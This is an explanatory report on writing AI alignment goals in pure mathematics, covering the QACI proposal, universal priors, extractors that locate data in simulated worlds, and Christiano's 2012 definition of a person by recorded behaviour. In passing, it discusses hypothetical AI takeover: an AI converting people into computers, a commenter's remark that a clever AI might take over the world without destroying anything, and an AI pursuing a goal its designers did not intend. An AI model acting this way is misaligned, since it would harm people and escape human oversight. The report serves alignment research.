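# Defining the actual world in mathematics so that a formal goal can point to human decision-makers

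## What a formal goal has to say about the world

In AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want, a formal goal is one written entirely in mathematics, with no words like "person" or "harm" for the AI to interpret. Since the early 2010s, a handful of researchers have tried to write one that would be safe to give to an AI far more capable than any human. Most of their proposals pick out certain people mathematically and let those people's judgement decide what the AI should do, rather than describing a good future.

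Mathematics has no terms for "here", "now" or "us". A formula can range over all programs, and so over every world a program can describe, but none of those worlds is labeled as the one we live in. A formal goal that refers to human decision-makers therefore needs one piece of mathematics to distinguish our world from the rest and another to find the right people in it. The proposals differ mostly in how they write those two parts.

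### Why put the goal in mathematics at all

In May 2023 Orthogonal, a newly announced research organisation, published its reasons for working this way. The obvious alternative is to find whatever inside a trained AI represents the things people care about, and attach the goal to that. Orthogonal's concern is that an AI's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world, continues to change as the AI learns, and may change beyond recognition if the AI redesigns itself.

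Suppose the designers define the goal using a concept of "healthy person" that the AI formed when it thought in terms of organs and symptoms. If the AI later switches to describing bodies molecule by molecule, there may be nothing in the new description that matches the old concept. There may also be several rough matches, in which case the goal doesn't specify which one counts.

A mathematical expression does not have this weakness, because a well-defined sum has the same value whatever concepts its reader has. Orthogonal therefore tests a goal by imagining a mathematical oracle with unlimited computing power that pursues it, and asking whether the oracle's actions would be desirable. If they would, the remaining task is to build an AI with limited computing power that approximates the oracle closely enough. A goal that passes this test is good above some level of capability, whereas Orthogonal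 fears that goals tied to an AI's own concepts are good only up to some level.

The argument is weaker than it first seems, because keeping the formula fixed also keeps its mistakes. If it defines a person badly, a smarter AI will not correct the definition. An AI whose goal rests on learned concepts might at least acquire a better concept of a person, which is one reason other researchers would rather point at such concepts. The case for formal goals is strongest where the definition needs only things whose mathematical form people already have right, such as programs, strings of bits and probabilities. How much can be defined with those alone is an open question.

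### One sum over all possible worlds

Also in 2023, Tamsin Leake of Orthogonal, with help from Julia Persson, wrote a dialogue between characters from the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion* that builds up a formal goal step by step. The goal, called QACI for "question-answer counterfactual interval", uses a large file on a real computer as the anchor for finding our world. Leake and Persson give the full mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, where they warn that the dialogue is not entirely up to date. The general form that the dialogue starts from is what matters here, because it also suits other proposals.

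The form gives each action a score between 0 and 1, and the AI's whole task is to find an action that scores high. An action is whatever the machine can output. Leake suggests a single Linux command, and expects that the best one would build and launch a better AI. To score an action, go through all the hypotheses, multiply three numbers for each, and add up the products. In single letters, which are not Leake's own notation:

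Score(*a*) = Σ P(*h*) × C(*h*) × G(*a*, *h*), summed over all hypotheses *h*

Here P(*h*) is the prior on the hypothesis *h*, C(*h*) is how closely *h* corresponds to our world, and G(*a*, *h*) is how good the action *a* is if *h* is true.

A hypothesis is a complete mathematical description of a possible world, together with a place in it. The description is usually a program that computes the world's history. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, for instance, hypotheses are programs that never halt, which suits a world that keeps producing new states. The program can be short even if the world is enormous, because it only has to specify some laws and a starting state, and running it computes the rest.

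The prior is the weight a hypothesis has before anyone looks at data. Most proposals base it on description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces an object. A million zeros have a small description length, because one line of code prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a description length close to a million bits, because no program can do much better than contain the whole record. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* defines the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, by taking all the Turing machines (idealised computers, each of which amounts to one program) that print a string when run without input. It weights them by description length, with each added bit halving the weight.

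*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) starts from two well-known objections to this prior. The first is that a program's length depends on which universal machine runs it, so there are many universal priors and no obvious choice among them. The second is that no program can compute any of them. The usual reply to the first objection is that the different priors converge as data accumulate. This reply is weaker for a formal goal than for ordinary prediction, because the data have to enter the goal through the correspondence factor, and the designers decide beforehand which data to include and how much they count.

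The prior may not need to contain the true description of our world. In *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, Leake makes this point about a chatbot that has to model its user. No hypothesis has to behave exactly like the real user, as long as some hypothesis leads the decisions back to that user and hypotheses that would turn the AI against its user do not get too much weight before then.

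The remaining part is the pointer, a piece of mathematics that picks out a particular thing inside a hypothesis, such as a person or a file. A pointer need not describe the thing's inner nature. One commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer*, an April 2024 post, compares this to how people use words. Someone who has never heard of atomic numbers can still refer to gold as the yellow metal that chemists call "gold", and anyone can refer to the contents of a closed box as "the contents of the box in front of me". But a formal goal is harder to write because its descriptions cannot use "chemists" or "in front of me".

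### A small example

An AI controls a dam's gate and can open it or keep it shut as a storm approaches. Suppose there are only three hypotheses about the world. In *Shore*, the town lies beside the lake above the dam, and its residents want the gate open. In *Valley*, the town lies below the dam, and they want it shut. In *Split*, there are houses both above and below the dam. *Shore* has the shortest program and the other two programs are each one bit longer, so the priors are a half, a quarter and a quarter.

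One correspondence measure checks only whether a hypothesis reproduces the designers' record of local rainfall, and all three hypotheses do so perfectly. A second measure also compares the hypothesis with an aerial photograph of the town, which fits *Valley* well but barely fits *Shore*. The last two columns show the residents' verdicts on each action.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Correspondence: rainfall | Correspondence: rainfall and photograph | Opening | Keeping shut |
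|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shore* | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| *Valley* | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| *Split* | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With the rainfall record alone, opening the gate scores 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.075 = 0.55, and keeping it shut scores 0 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. The AI therefore opens the gate, which floods the town if it lies in the valley. With the photograph, opening scores 0.045 + 0.0225 + 0.0375 = 0.105 and keeping it shut scores 0 + 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30, so the gate stays shut. Both scores are lower with the photograph, but only the comparison between actions matters. The preferences and the prior are the same in both calculations.

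The prior also penalises complexity. Each extra bit needed to describe a world halves its weight, so a world that takes one more bit than another needs twice the correspondence value to count equally, and one that takes ten more bits needs 1,024 times the value. A measure that gives wrong worlds a hundredth of what it gives the right one can make up for six extra bits, a factor of 64, but not for seven, a factor of 128. Our world, with its people and their computers, surely takes far more than seven bits beyond the simplest rivals, so if the measure gives partial credit freely, simple wrong worlds will dominate the calculation. They distort the choice between two actions only if one action is better than the other in those worlds, because a world in which both are equally good adds the same amount to both scores.

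### "But nobody can compute that"

The sum takes a minute with three hypotheses, but with all programs it has infinitely many terms, so no computer could ever finish it. Newcomers tend to raise this objection first. *The formal goal is a pointer* reports several versions of it, including that a civilisation able to run such simulations could simply upload some humans instead.

The author answers that the AI has to work out what the formula amounts to but never has to carry out the calculation, just as a mathematician can prove that a particular program runs forever without running it. In Leake's more everyday example, the question of what a friend in the next room is probably thinking about is read as a question about every universe that starts simply and leads to that room. That question is hopeless to compute, yet people who know the friend guess fairly well. A capable AI could guess at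 least as well, and it could ask a human if it got stuck.

This seems right as far as it goes, but it has a risk, which *The formal goal is a pointer* acknowledges. An AI clever enough to notice that a formula amounts to human values is also clever enough to notice when it amounts to something else, and it will then pursue that instead, regardless of what the designers intended.

### Which world, where in it, and whose judgement

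The formula must meet three separate conditions to describe anything its designers would want, and the dam example can fail each one.

*Which world?* This is the mistake in the example: the AI acts for the residents of *Shore*, who do not exist.

A complete description of a world does not mark any spot in it as the relevant one. Even if a formula picks out the right universe and the right valley in it, that universe also contains the same valley three centuries ago, and perhaps a detailed simulation of it on a computer. Traditional models of rational action obscure this problem by treating the agent as separate from its environment and able to act on it from outside. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems with that approach and considers agents that are part of the world they have to model.

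Leake points out that if the goal avoided describing the world and referred only to the AI's own inputs, the AI could meet it by tampering with them. An example of such a goal is to produce the output after which the incoming data look like data from a nice world. She instead starts from the whole universe and asks what the AI somewhere inside it should do, an approach she takes from the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA proposal. She also notes that the choice of world can be treated as a choice of place. If one program runs all other programs, there is only one world, and all uncertainty is about where in it we are. By her account, the mathematics is much the same either way, and finding us is no easier.

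A formal goal must also specify whose judgement to use. Even if the formula finds the right valley in the right week, it could point to a contractor who makes a living from flood repairs, and the gate would still open.

### Leaving the judgement to people

In the dam example, the residents supply the numbers in the last two columns. The designers might have done well filling them in themselves for one dam, but few people think they would do well for everything a very capable AI could affect. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist quoted in Quanta Magazine, says that a highly competent machine and people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly are enough to cause catastrophe.

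Indirect normativity is an attempt to do without such a specification. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* page defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. In the formula, G(*a*, *h*) then changes from a list of good things to an instruction to find certain people in *h* and use the score they would give *a*, perhaps after long reflection. Leake's scheme does this literally, using mathematics to describe the world only so that it can point at the humans who will decide how to score actions.

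The approach ties the AI to what people think at one moment, and one character in Leake's dialogue objects that values should be free to develop. The others reply that reasonable people would account for this when asked what the AI should do. Such people would ask for conditions under which people can keep reflecting and choosing, rather than demand that everyone watch the most popular television show of 2023 forever.

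Much then depends on what "reasonable" means. Under *The formal goal is a pointer*, a commenter asks whether Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the wrong values or had the right values and reasoned poorly. If their values were wrong, a formal goal should not point to people like them, but nobody could have been sure who they were before the disaster. The post's author is 60% confident that nearly everyone would converge on nearly the same values if they were rational enough, and admits that the problem is huge if they would not. The commenter would not want an AI to maximise even the commenter's own idealised values, because a person given control of the universe may not want what they wanted in ordinary life. The commenter would rather design a social process that most people have reason to trust, and point the goal at that. The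 commenter's argument is stronger, since 60% confidence is low for a goal that cannot be changed. But a social process also consists of people in a particular place, so the formula would still have to locate them.

### Defining the goal and building the AI

Orthogonal plans to write a formal goal that leads to good worlds when pursued, and to design an AI that pursues any formal goal it is given. Leake insists that researchers treat these as separate problems, working on each as if the other were solved and not answering a difficulty in one by turning to the other. She deliberately says little about how to build the AI because she thinks publishing a working method would be dangerous. Orthogonal did not expect the plan to save more than half of all possible futures, or perhaps even a tenth.

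The separation is not complete, because an AI may act before it has understood what its formula amounts to and do something terrible in the meantime, even if an unlimited oracle with the same goal would behave well. The commenter who brought up Mao also raised this problem, and *The formal goal is a pointer* agrees that it calls for some further safeguard. Still, skill in building the AI cannot make up for a formula that points at the wrong people, and one can look for that fault with pencil and paper. The rest of this report concerns the definition of the goal and assumes an AI that would pursue it faithfully.

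## Matching a universe to our data with the shortest extractor

In the dam example, somebody decided that the photograph fits *Valley* at 0.9 and *Shore* at 0.1. A formal goal needs a rule that produces such numbers for every hypothesis, including the ones nobody has thought of.

The simplest rule uses two programs. A universe program computes the whole history of a world, and an extractor reads a piece of data out of that history. The designers choose some data, such as a large file on a disk in their office. A pair of programs matches if the extractor outputs exactly that data, and each bit in either program halves the pair's weight. A universe therefore corresponds well to ours if a short extractor can read the designers' data out of it.

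Let *U* be the universe program, *E* the extractor, *D* the data, and |*U*| and |*E*| the lengths of the programs in bits. The first two factors of the score are then:

P(*U*) × C(*U*) = 2^(−|*U*|) × Σ 2^(−|*E*|), summed over all extractors *E* that output *D* when run on *U*

Because the lengths add, a simpler universe can make up for a more complicated extractor, and vice versa. A universe that is 50 bits shorter but needs an extractor 60 bits longer loses by ten bits, a factor of 1,024. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* illustrates the trade-off with a toy world of coloured tiles. One hypothesis has complicated laws for how the tiles change and a simple link between a tile's shade and the colour an observer sees. In the other, neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades and nothing else happens, but the link needs an exception for gray tiles to the north, which look black. Both hypotheses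 fit the observations, so only their total length can decide between them.

### Where the halving comes from

The halving comes from the universal prior. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* derives this prior from the assumption that some program computes our world and that we have no idea which. Suppose we choose each bit of a program by tossing a coin, then run the program on a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine given the right instructions. The chance of tossing one particular ten-bit program is 1 in 1,024, and each further bit halves it.

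The universal prior of a string is the chance that a program made this way prints it. If only two programs print a string, one ten bits long and the other twelve, its prior is 1/1,024 + 1/4,096, or 5/4,096. The shortest program usually supplies much of the total, so people often speak of the prior as if it depended on description length alone.

The sum is finite because no program may be the beginning of another. Without this condition, there would be 1,024 ten-bit programs with a weight of 1/1,024 each, which add up to one. The same would be true of every other length, so the total would be infinite. The condition limits the total weight of all programs to at most one, so the sum behaves like a probability.

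### An older use of the same idea

Extractors first came up in a different debate, about where in a vast or infinite reality a person should expect to find themselves. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed the idea on a mailing list about the theory that every possible universe exists. Another member, Hal Finney, summed it up as the universal distribution (another name for the universal prior) plus the "absolute self selection assumption", which gives the acronym UDASSA. *Summary of UDASSA* defines the assumption as the view that a person should think of their present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, with the odds given by the universal prior.

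Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, suspected that most of the weight of observers like us comes from two-part programs, in which one part creates a universe and the other selects the observer. He thought the two parts together could be much smaller than a program with the observer written into it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached the same view independently. In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011), he argues that the shortest way to describe his own thoughts is to describe the universe and then point to where in it they occur.

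A commenter objected that describing a universe and a pointer to the thoughts within it must take longer than describing the thoughts directly, since the universe contains the thoughts and a great deal more. Christiano replied that description length is the length of the shortest recipe, regardless of how much the recipe produces along the way. A few laws can generate a universe, whereas listing the contents of a brain takes an enormous number of bits. The commenter accepted this but doubted that our universe is the only good recipe. Some smaller and stranger world might produce the same thoughts from a shorter description, and the commenter could find no good argument either way on whether all of quantum mechanics is implicit in the mind of Socrates. Nobody settled the question. This second objection is weaker when the data are a large file from a modern computer, because it is hard to see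 what smaller world would produce all of it.

UDASSA also relies on the assumption that the shortest programs divide into a universe and an extractor. They might instead mix the two in a way that saves bits. A formal goal can avoid this problem because its designers can require every hypothesis to come in two parts.

Copies are harder to deal with. In *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, which reprints the 2007 posts where he rejected his own idea, Wei Dai imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. Every copy then has to guess whether it landed on 0, and a right guess secures money for your family. Counting the original upload in each, the ten outcomes contain 100 copies of you, and 91 of them are in the outcome where the die lands on 0. The assumption therefore gives that outcome a probability of 0.91.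 Dai would still guess that the die did not land on 0, because that guess helps his family in nine outcomes out of ten.

A commenter doubted the 0.91, since naming one copy among so many takes extra bits. The 0.91 and the objection can each be right, depending on how the extractor works. If it finds a copy by its position in space, specifying each copy takes the same number of bits however many there are, so 91 copies together get 91 times the weight of one. If it first finds the whole group and then picks a copy by number, the choice takes about 6.5 more bits, which divides each copy's weight by 91 and cancels the gain.

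In a formal goal, the first kind of extractor would let a universe with a thousand copies of the designers' file outweigh an equally simple one with a single copy, regardless of what the people in each universe want. Counting only the shortest extractor for each universe would not help much, because one of a thousand scattered copies will probably have an address about ten bits shorter than usual, which restores the factor of a thousand.

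The copies within one universe don't count equally either. A commenter on Christiano's post asked whether a person living near an easily described landmark, such as a very large black hole, could have a shorter pointer. They could, and a pointer ten bits shorter would give that person 1,024 times the weight of an identical person elsewhere. The difference looks absurd as a claim about how real the two people are, but some unevenness is unavoidable in an infinite universe, because infinitely many equal shares cannot add up to one. It does little harm to a formal goal if the copies live in identical surroundings and would give the same verdicts. If their verdicts would differ, the result depends partly on which copy has the shortest pointer.

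### What an address costs

We can test whether the measure can find our world by comparing two extractors that output the same one-gigabyte file. The first stores the file inside itself and ignores the universe. The second reads the file from the place and time where it exists in the universe. We assume that running the universe program gives exactly one sequence of events.

The second extractor needs an address. The finest resolution anyone could reasonably want is the Planck length (about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres) and the Planck time (about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds), the scales at which current theories of space and time stop being reliable. The number of bits in a coordinate is the base-2 logarithm of the number of positions it can take.

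| Coordinate | Range | Number of positions | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three directions in space | 93 billion light-years | 5.4 × 10⁶¹ | 205 |
| Time | 13.8 billion years | 8.1 × 10⁶⁰ | 202 |

Three spatial coordinates and a time, 817 bits in total, are enough to specify any point in the history of the observable universe. The file has eight billion bits, about ten million times as many.

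Besides the address, the extractor needs instructions for turning magnetised grains on a disk into ones and zeros in the right order. The universe program needs laws and a starting state. Nobody knows how long the instructions or the universe program would be, but if each takes a million bits, the total is about two million bits, against eight billion for storing the file. If a good compression program could shrink the file to a tenth of its size, the universe with an address would still be 400 times shorter. This calculation leaves out the bits that random events in a quantum world would add.

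The comparison depends on the file being large. Thirty years of daily rainfall figures, at ten bits each, take about 110,000 bits. Under the same guesses, storing that record in the extractor takes far fewer bits than finding and reading it in our universe. The extractor then outputs the record without reading any universe, so every universe matches equally well and the data don't help identify which one is ours.

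### Why the extractor has to cost something

If the weight counted only the length of the universe program and ignored the length of the extractor, the best universe would be a very short program that counts up in binary and writes the numbers one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on for ever. Every finite string appears somewhere in this sequence, including our file and a complete record of our universe. Hutter (2009) uses this example in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* to show the problem with theories that explain our world by postulating ever larger realities.

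The counting universe saves nothing, because the address of a string in its list is the string itself. For example, 10110 is the twenty-second number in the list, and 22 in binary is 10110. For our file, the address is about eight billion bits long. Hutter concludes that a complete theory has to describe where the observer is as well as the universe, and that simplicity has to apply to both. When the length of the extractor is counted too, the total description using the counting universe is billions of bits longer than the one using ours.

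This deals with an extractor that uses a long address. An older and more general worry, from the philosophy of mind, is that an extractor can find anything in any world if it is free to choose what the world's parts stand for.

### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. British traffic lights, for example, cycle through four states: red, red and amber together, green, and amber.

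Take a rock that warms steadily in the morning sun, so that it is never at the same temperature twice. Record it at eight moments and label each temperature with a state of the lights:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| Label | red | red and amber | green | amber | red | red and amber | green | amber |

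Suppose we define "red" as "at 20.0 or 20.4 degrees", and define the other three states in the same way. Whenever the rock is "red", it next becomes "red and amber", as the rules require. Under these definitions, the rock has gone through two cycles of the traffic lights. The same trick works for a longer run or a larger automaton, as long as the rock keeps changing and somebody writes enough labels.

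The mathematician Max Newman had made a related point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's claim that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Any seven pebbles have relations with exactly the same structure as those in a family of seven people, because one can pair each pebble with a person and count two pebbles as "related" whenever the two people are. The claim that some relation with a given structure exists therefore means only that there are enough objects. If a formal goal requires a world with the right structure but lets any relation count, any world with enough objects satisfies it.

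The length penalty on extractors answers the crude version of both arguments. An arbitrary table that labels the rock with one of four states needs about two bits for every moment, so the labels for a long, irregular run are as long as the run itself. The extractor gets little weight because the rock does nothing to shorten it.

But an extractor can also ignore the universe it receives, run the program for our universe itself, and read the file from the result. It works equally well on any universe, even an empty one. It must contain both the program for our universe and the ordinary extractor, plus perhaps ten bits that tell it to ignore its input.

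The damage is limited. A false universe paired with this extractor gets the correct pair's weight, divided by 1,024 for the extra ten bits and multiplied by the false universe's own prior. The priors of all universes add up to at most one, so all the false universes together get at most about a thousandth of the correct pair's weight. Most of them contain nobody with an opinion, and they add the same amount to every action. But the ten bits are a guess, and on a machine where "ignore the input" takes one bit, the false universes could have up to half as much weight as the true one.

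### Chalmers's reply

The philosopher David Chalmers answered Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). A real traffic light passes through the right states in the right order, and if it had been green when it was actually red, it would have turned amber next. Putnam's labels cover only the temperatures that the rock actually had, so they don't specify which state would have followed at any other temperature.

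Chalmers found that this requirement alone is too weak for automata that take no input. If an object contains one part that changes steadily, like a clock, and another that stays wherever it is set, like a dial, one can label the combinations of their states so that all the "had it been" statements are true. He therefore also required that the automaton's state consist of several parts, that each part correspond to a separate region of the object, and that the regions influence one another according to the automaton's rules.

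A traffic light has three lamps, and each of its four states is a combination of lamps that are on or off. The rock would need three separate regions, and whether the "amber" region comes on next would have to depend on the current state of all three, even for combinations that never occur. A rock that warms evenly has no such regions.

The same test applies to extractors if we change one bit of the file inside the described universe and run the extractor again. An extractor that reads the file will output the changed bit, whereas one that ignores the universe will output the original file. The test therefore excludes an extractor that runs our universe internally, even where the length penalty barely excludes it. The test doesn't exclude the counting universe, because an extractor that reads digits at a given address there would also output the changed digit, so only the length penalty excludes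 that universe.

Chalmers's stricter condition is harder to apply to arbitrary programs because it requires dividing the object into regions of space. Physical objects such as rocks and brains have such regions, but a universe program may store its world in a form where nothing corresponds to a region. The formal goal would then have to define what counts as a separate part.

### Aaronson's reply

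In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. Somebody has to translate a chess position into a state of the water, and a later state of the water back into a move. Aaronson asks how much computation this translation takes. If a program that uses the waterfall could find its moves just as easily without it, the waterfall is not computing anything about chess. With a real chess computer, the translation is trivial and the machine computes the moves.

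His argument compares how the work grows as the problems get larger, but a single file has no larger versions. A plain limit on the extractor's running time can do the same job. An extractor that can jump straight to an address has to read billions of bits, which should take well under 10¹⁵ steps. Computing the history of our universe takes at least one step for each unit of Planck time, or about 10⁶¹ steps, and far more if every region of space needs its own steps. The designers have to choose a limit, but any limit between those two figures allows an extractor that reads the data from an address and rules out one that simulates the universe itself. For this purpose, Aaronson's reply seems the more useful of the two.

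Neither reply rules out a detailed simulation of the Earth on a computer in some other universe, where other agents might even run it to influence the outcome. The simulated disk responds to changes as a real one does, and the computer in that universe does most of the computation. With the two replies, there is again a fact about which worlds contain something organised like our file and its surroundings, whether those surroundings consist of atoms or of numbers in a memory.

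A simulation may still have a lower weight, because an extractor has to get through more layers to reach the data. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, which discusses a similar problem about consciousness, lists several: electrical components make up logic gates, gates carry out machine code, and machine code runs programs in higher languages. If an extractor has to describe each layer, each one makes it longer. A short general definition of when a physical thing implements a computation would remove this penalty. The post's author suspects that such a definition exists but calls the problem unsolved, and adds that the right definition might not be computable, in which case no extractor could contain it.

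### Which machine

All these lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. Switching from one machine to another can lengthen the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter. But as a commenter on Christiano's post remarked, that number can be large enough to make the prior agree with almost any laws of physics, so the bound is less reassuring than people often take it to be.

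Suppose a machine has a two-bit instruction that prints the designers' file. On this machine, that instruction is the shortest extractor for every universe, so the measure no longer distinguishes between universes. Writing an interpreter for the machine in an ordinary programming language would take about eight billion bits, because the interpreter has to contain the file. One can therefore exclude the machine by allowing only machines that are easy to describe in a familiar language. This is a sensible precaution, but the choice of familiar language is also arbitrary.

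A weak argument for simplicity holds on every machine. At most a thousand programs can each have a probability of a thousandth or more, so any prior over infinitely many programs must eventually give long programs less and less probability. This doesn't show that each extra bit should halve a program's probability, or that our universe comes early in the order.

Dai said he abandoned UDASSA partly because no machine is uniquely suitable. He also objected to the universal prior because computation is a small part of mathematics. The prior gives no weight to a universe that contains, for example, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can do in general. Finney, in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, accepted this as a reason for caution unless one is absolutely certain that such devices cannot exist. Dai worried that an AI built on the prior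 would keep denying their existence whatever it observed. The mistake would be permanent in a formal goal that nobody can revise, but it would cause trouble only if no computable universe resembled ours closely enough to lead to the right people.

### Which moment

The address calculation used 202 bits to specify the time, assuming that every moment from the beginning until now takes the same number of bits. A program that runs forever has no last moment, so its moments can't all have equal weight. As Leake points out, an endlessly growing world may contain a given person at infinitely many places, and the finite weight of the program as a whole doesn't solve this. The weight therefore has to decrease over time in some way.

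Halving the weight at every time step is the most obvious rule, but it works very badly. If one step is one unit of Planck time, locating our present moment takes 8 × 10⁶⁰ bits, and storing the file in the extractor takes far fewer. A slower exponential decay, such as halving every billion years, avoids this but requires the designers to choose a period. It also still penalizes late events severely. A copy of our century that appeared when the universe was a hundred times its present age would take 1,366 more bits to locate.

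Leake prefers to divide the weight by the square of the number of steps. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on is finite, about 1.64, so this gives proper probabilities. Locating our moment then takes about 405 bits, and a copy a hundred times later gets 10,000 times less weight, a difference of 13 bits. The alternative is to weight each moment by the description length of its number. Our moment would then take at most about 220 bits, and a moment with a round number such as 2²⁰⁰ would take far fewer than its neighbours. Leake finds the inverse square more natural because it does not use the universal prior a second time.

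Squaring the number of steps is not the only option. Dividing by the number of steps itself gives an infinite sum, but dividing by any power of it greater than one gives a finite sum. With a power of 1.1, our moment takes about 226 bits, some 180 fewer than with the square. This difference matters whenever a false universe has a matching file much earlier in its history than ours does.

The designers also have to define a step. Leake considers a program that computes every branch of a quantum universe in turn, with the number of branches doubling at each moment. Each moment takes twice as long to compute as the one before, so a weighting by computing steps gives our present almost no weight. She notes that under this weighting, our existence is evidence against the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which all the branches are real. Counting moments of the world's own history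 instead would avoid that conclusion, but the formula would then need a definition of a moment that applies to every program.

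## Christiano's definition of a person by recorded behaviour

Even if an extractor finds a universe that contains the designers' file, a formal goal still has to find the people in it. In April 2012 Paul Christiano published a goal that identifies a person directly, without first finding a universe. The designers record one person's brain in detail, and the goal specifies the simplest program that would produce the same recording. It then defines what that program would do with an unlimited computer and plenty of time, and the result is used to grade the AI.

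In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) wrote that his proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that is "not terrible", meaning that it does not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without caveats. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling an AI. When he announced the post on the forum LessWrong, in *formalizing value extrapolation*, he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that people could now state their objections concretely, which commenters did at length.

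### From a recording to a number

The definition combines a person, called H, with an ideal computer, called T.

To define H, the designers record the person's inputs and outputs. Any program that produces the same outputs from the same inputs is a candidate. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes the chosen candidate as the simplest system that would match high-resolution data about a real human. The designers can also use the whole universal prior, discarding the candidates that contradict the record and weighting the outputs of the rest by their prior probabilities. The two rules usually agree if the shortest candidate is much shorter than the others.

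T is easier to define. Christiano thought that a Turing machine with an input tape would do, or a formal specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. H reads T's screen and types something, T runs it and shows the result, and H types again. Writing *x* for the screens and *y* for what H types, in notation that is not Christiano's:

*y*ₙ = H(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) and *x*ₙ₊₁ = T(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ)

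Given the first screen, these two rules determine the whole exchange, even if nobody ever runs it. Christiano expected the person to begin by creating pleasant surroundings and company, either copies of themselves or other people reconstructed by simulating worlds like Earth. Eventually, after deliberating, this community submits a number, say between 0 and 1, and the AI's only goal is to make that number high.

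*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the result to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but hard to compute. The essay treats the output as a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. But in the 2012 discussion, Christiano said the process would probably output a single number, which the AI would try to control.

Mathematics has already fixed the number the AI is asked to raise, but that number can depend on what the AI's program does, because the program is also a piece of mathematics that the deliberators can study. Suppose they simulate a world like Earth, find the AI there in charge of a dam, and submit 0.9 if it keeps the gate shut and 0.1 if it opens the gate. The AI can't run their simulation, but it can reason that if its program opens the gate, the number will be 0.1. This is the reasoning used in updateless decision theory,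 in which an agent chooses its program's output by taking into account everything that depends on that output, including other people's calculations about it.

### A record in place of a world

In the general formula from the dam example, a hypothesis would now be a program that turns inputs into outputs, and its correspondence is 1 if it reproduces the record exactly and 0 otherwise. The goal specifies only the simplest source of these data, without including laws of physics, an address or any mention of Earth.

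This leaves the deliberators to solve the problem of finding our world. They cannot judge what the AI did at the dam until they have found the right dam among all the worlds they could simulate. They are in a much better position to do this than the designers, since they have unlimited computing power and the recorded person's memories of Earth, and can correct a bad search method when they notice the problem. A formula written in advance has none of these advantages. Delegating the search seems to me a sound method as long as the right person is doing the searching.

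The AI also has to connect its goal, which contains a long string of brain data, to its surroundings. It must work out that the simplest source of that string is a person like those nearby. Christiano hoped that it could then learn about the number by watching people or asking them. He had doubts about the earlier step, in which the AI looks at the world and draws mathematical conclusions from the assumption that its environment is a draw from a universal prior.

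A commenter strengthened this doubt with a variation in which the definition contains a cryptographic hash of the brain data instead of the data themselves. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from the data but nobody can feasibly turn back into them. The definition would recover the data by trying every possibility, so it would give the same number as before, but an AI that studied the hash would learn nothing about people. An AI may therefore be unable to draw conclusions about its goal that seem obvious to the designers. The proposal's defence is that the AI could use the models that people have of one another, or ask them. The commenter doubted that an AI with modest computing power could form a usable model of a human even from the plain data, or know what to ask. The plain data are much more helpful than a hash, though, because the AI can compare them with other brains.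 The AI could identify the person even from the hash if the original scans were still on a disk in the laboratory, since hashing that file and comparing the results takes little computation.

Other commenters worried that the AI would convert everything in reach, including people, into computers to work out the number. One commenter replied that an AI clever enough to see that taking over the world serves its goal could also see that it should do so without destroying anything. This is plausible for an AI that already understands what the definition is about, but less so for one that still regards the brain data as an unexplained string.

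### Two programs that fit the same record

Suppose the recorded person is an engineer at the dam and the record contains only four answers about the gate. Two short programs reproduce all four. Program A opens the gate whenever the water is above five metres. Program B does the same up to ten metres but keeps the gate shut above that, because the engineer knows that a faster flow would wash away the dam's foundations.

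| Water level | 2 m | 4 m | 6 m | 8 m | 12 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's answer | shut | shut | open | open | never asked |
| Program A (20 bits) | shut | shut | open | open | open |
| Program B (23 bits) | shut | shut | open | open | shut |

Both programs have a correspondence of 1. Program A is three bits shorter than B, so it has eight times the weight, and the definition gives a probability of 8/9 that the engineer would open the gate at 12 metres. The dam then fails, even though the record contains nothing false and the engineer would have given the right answer if asked.

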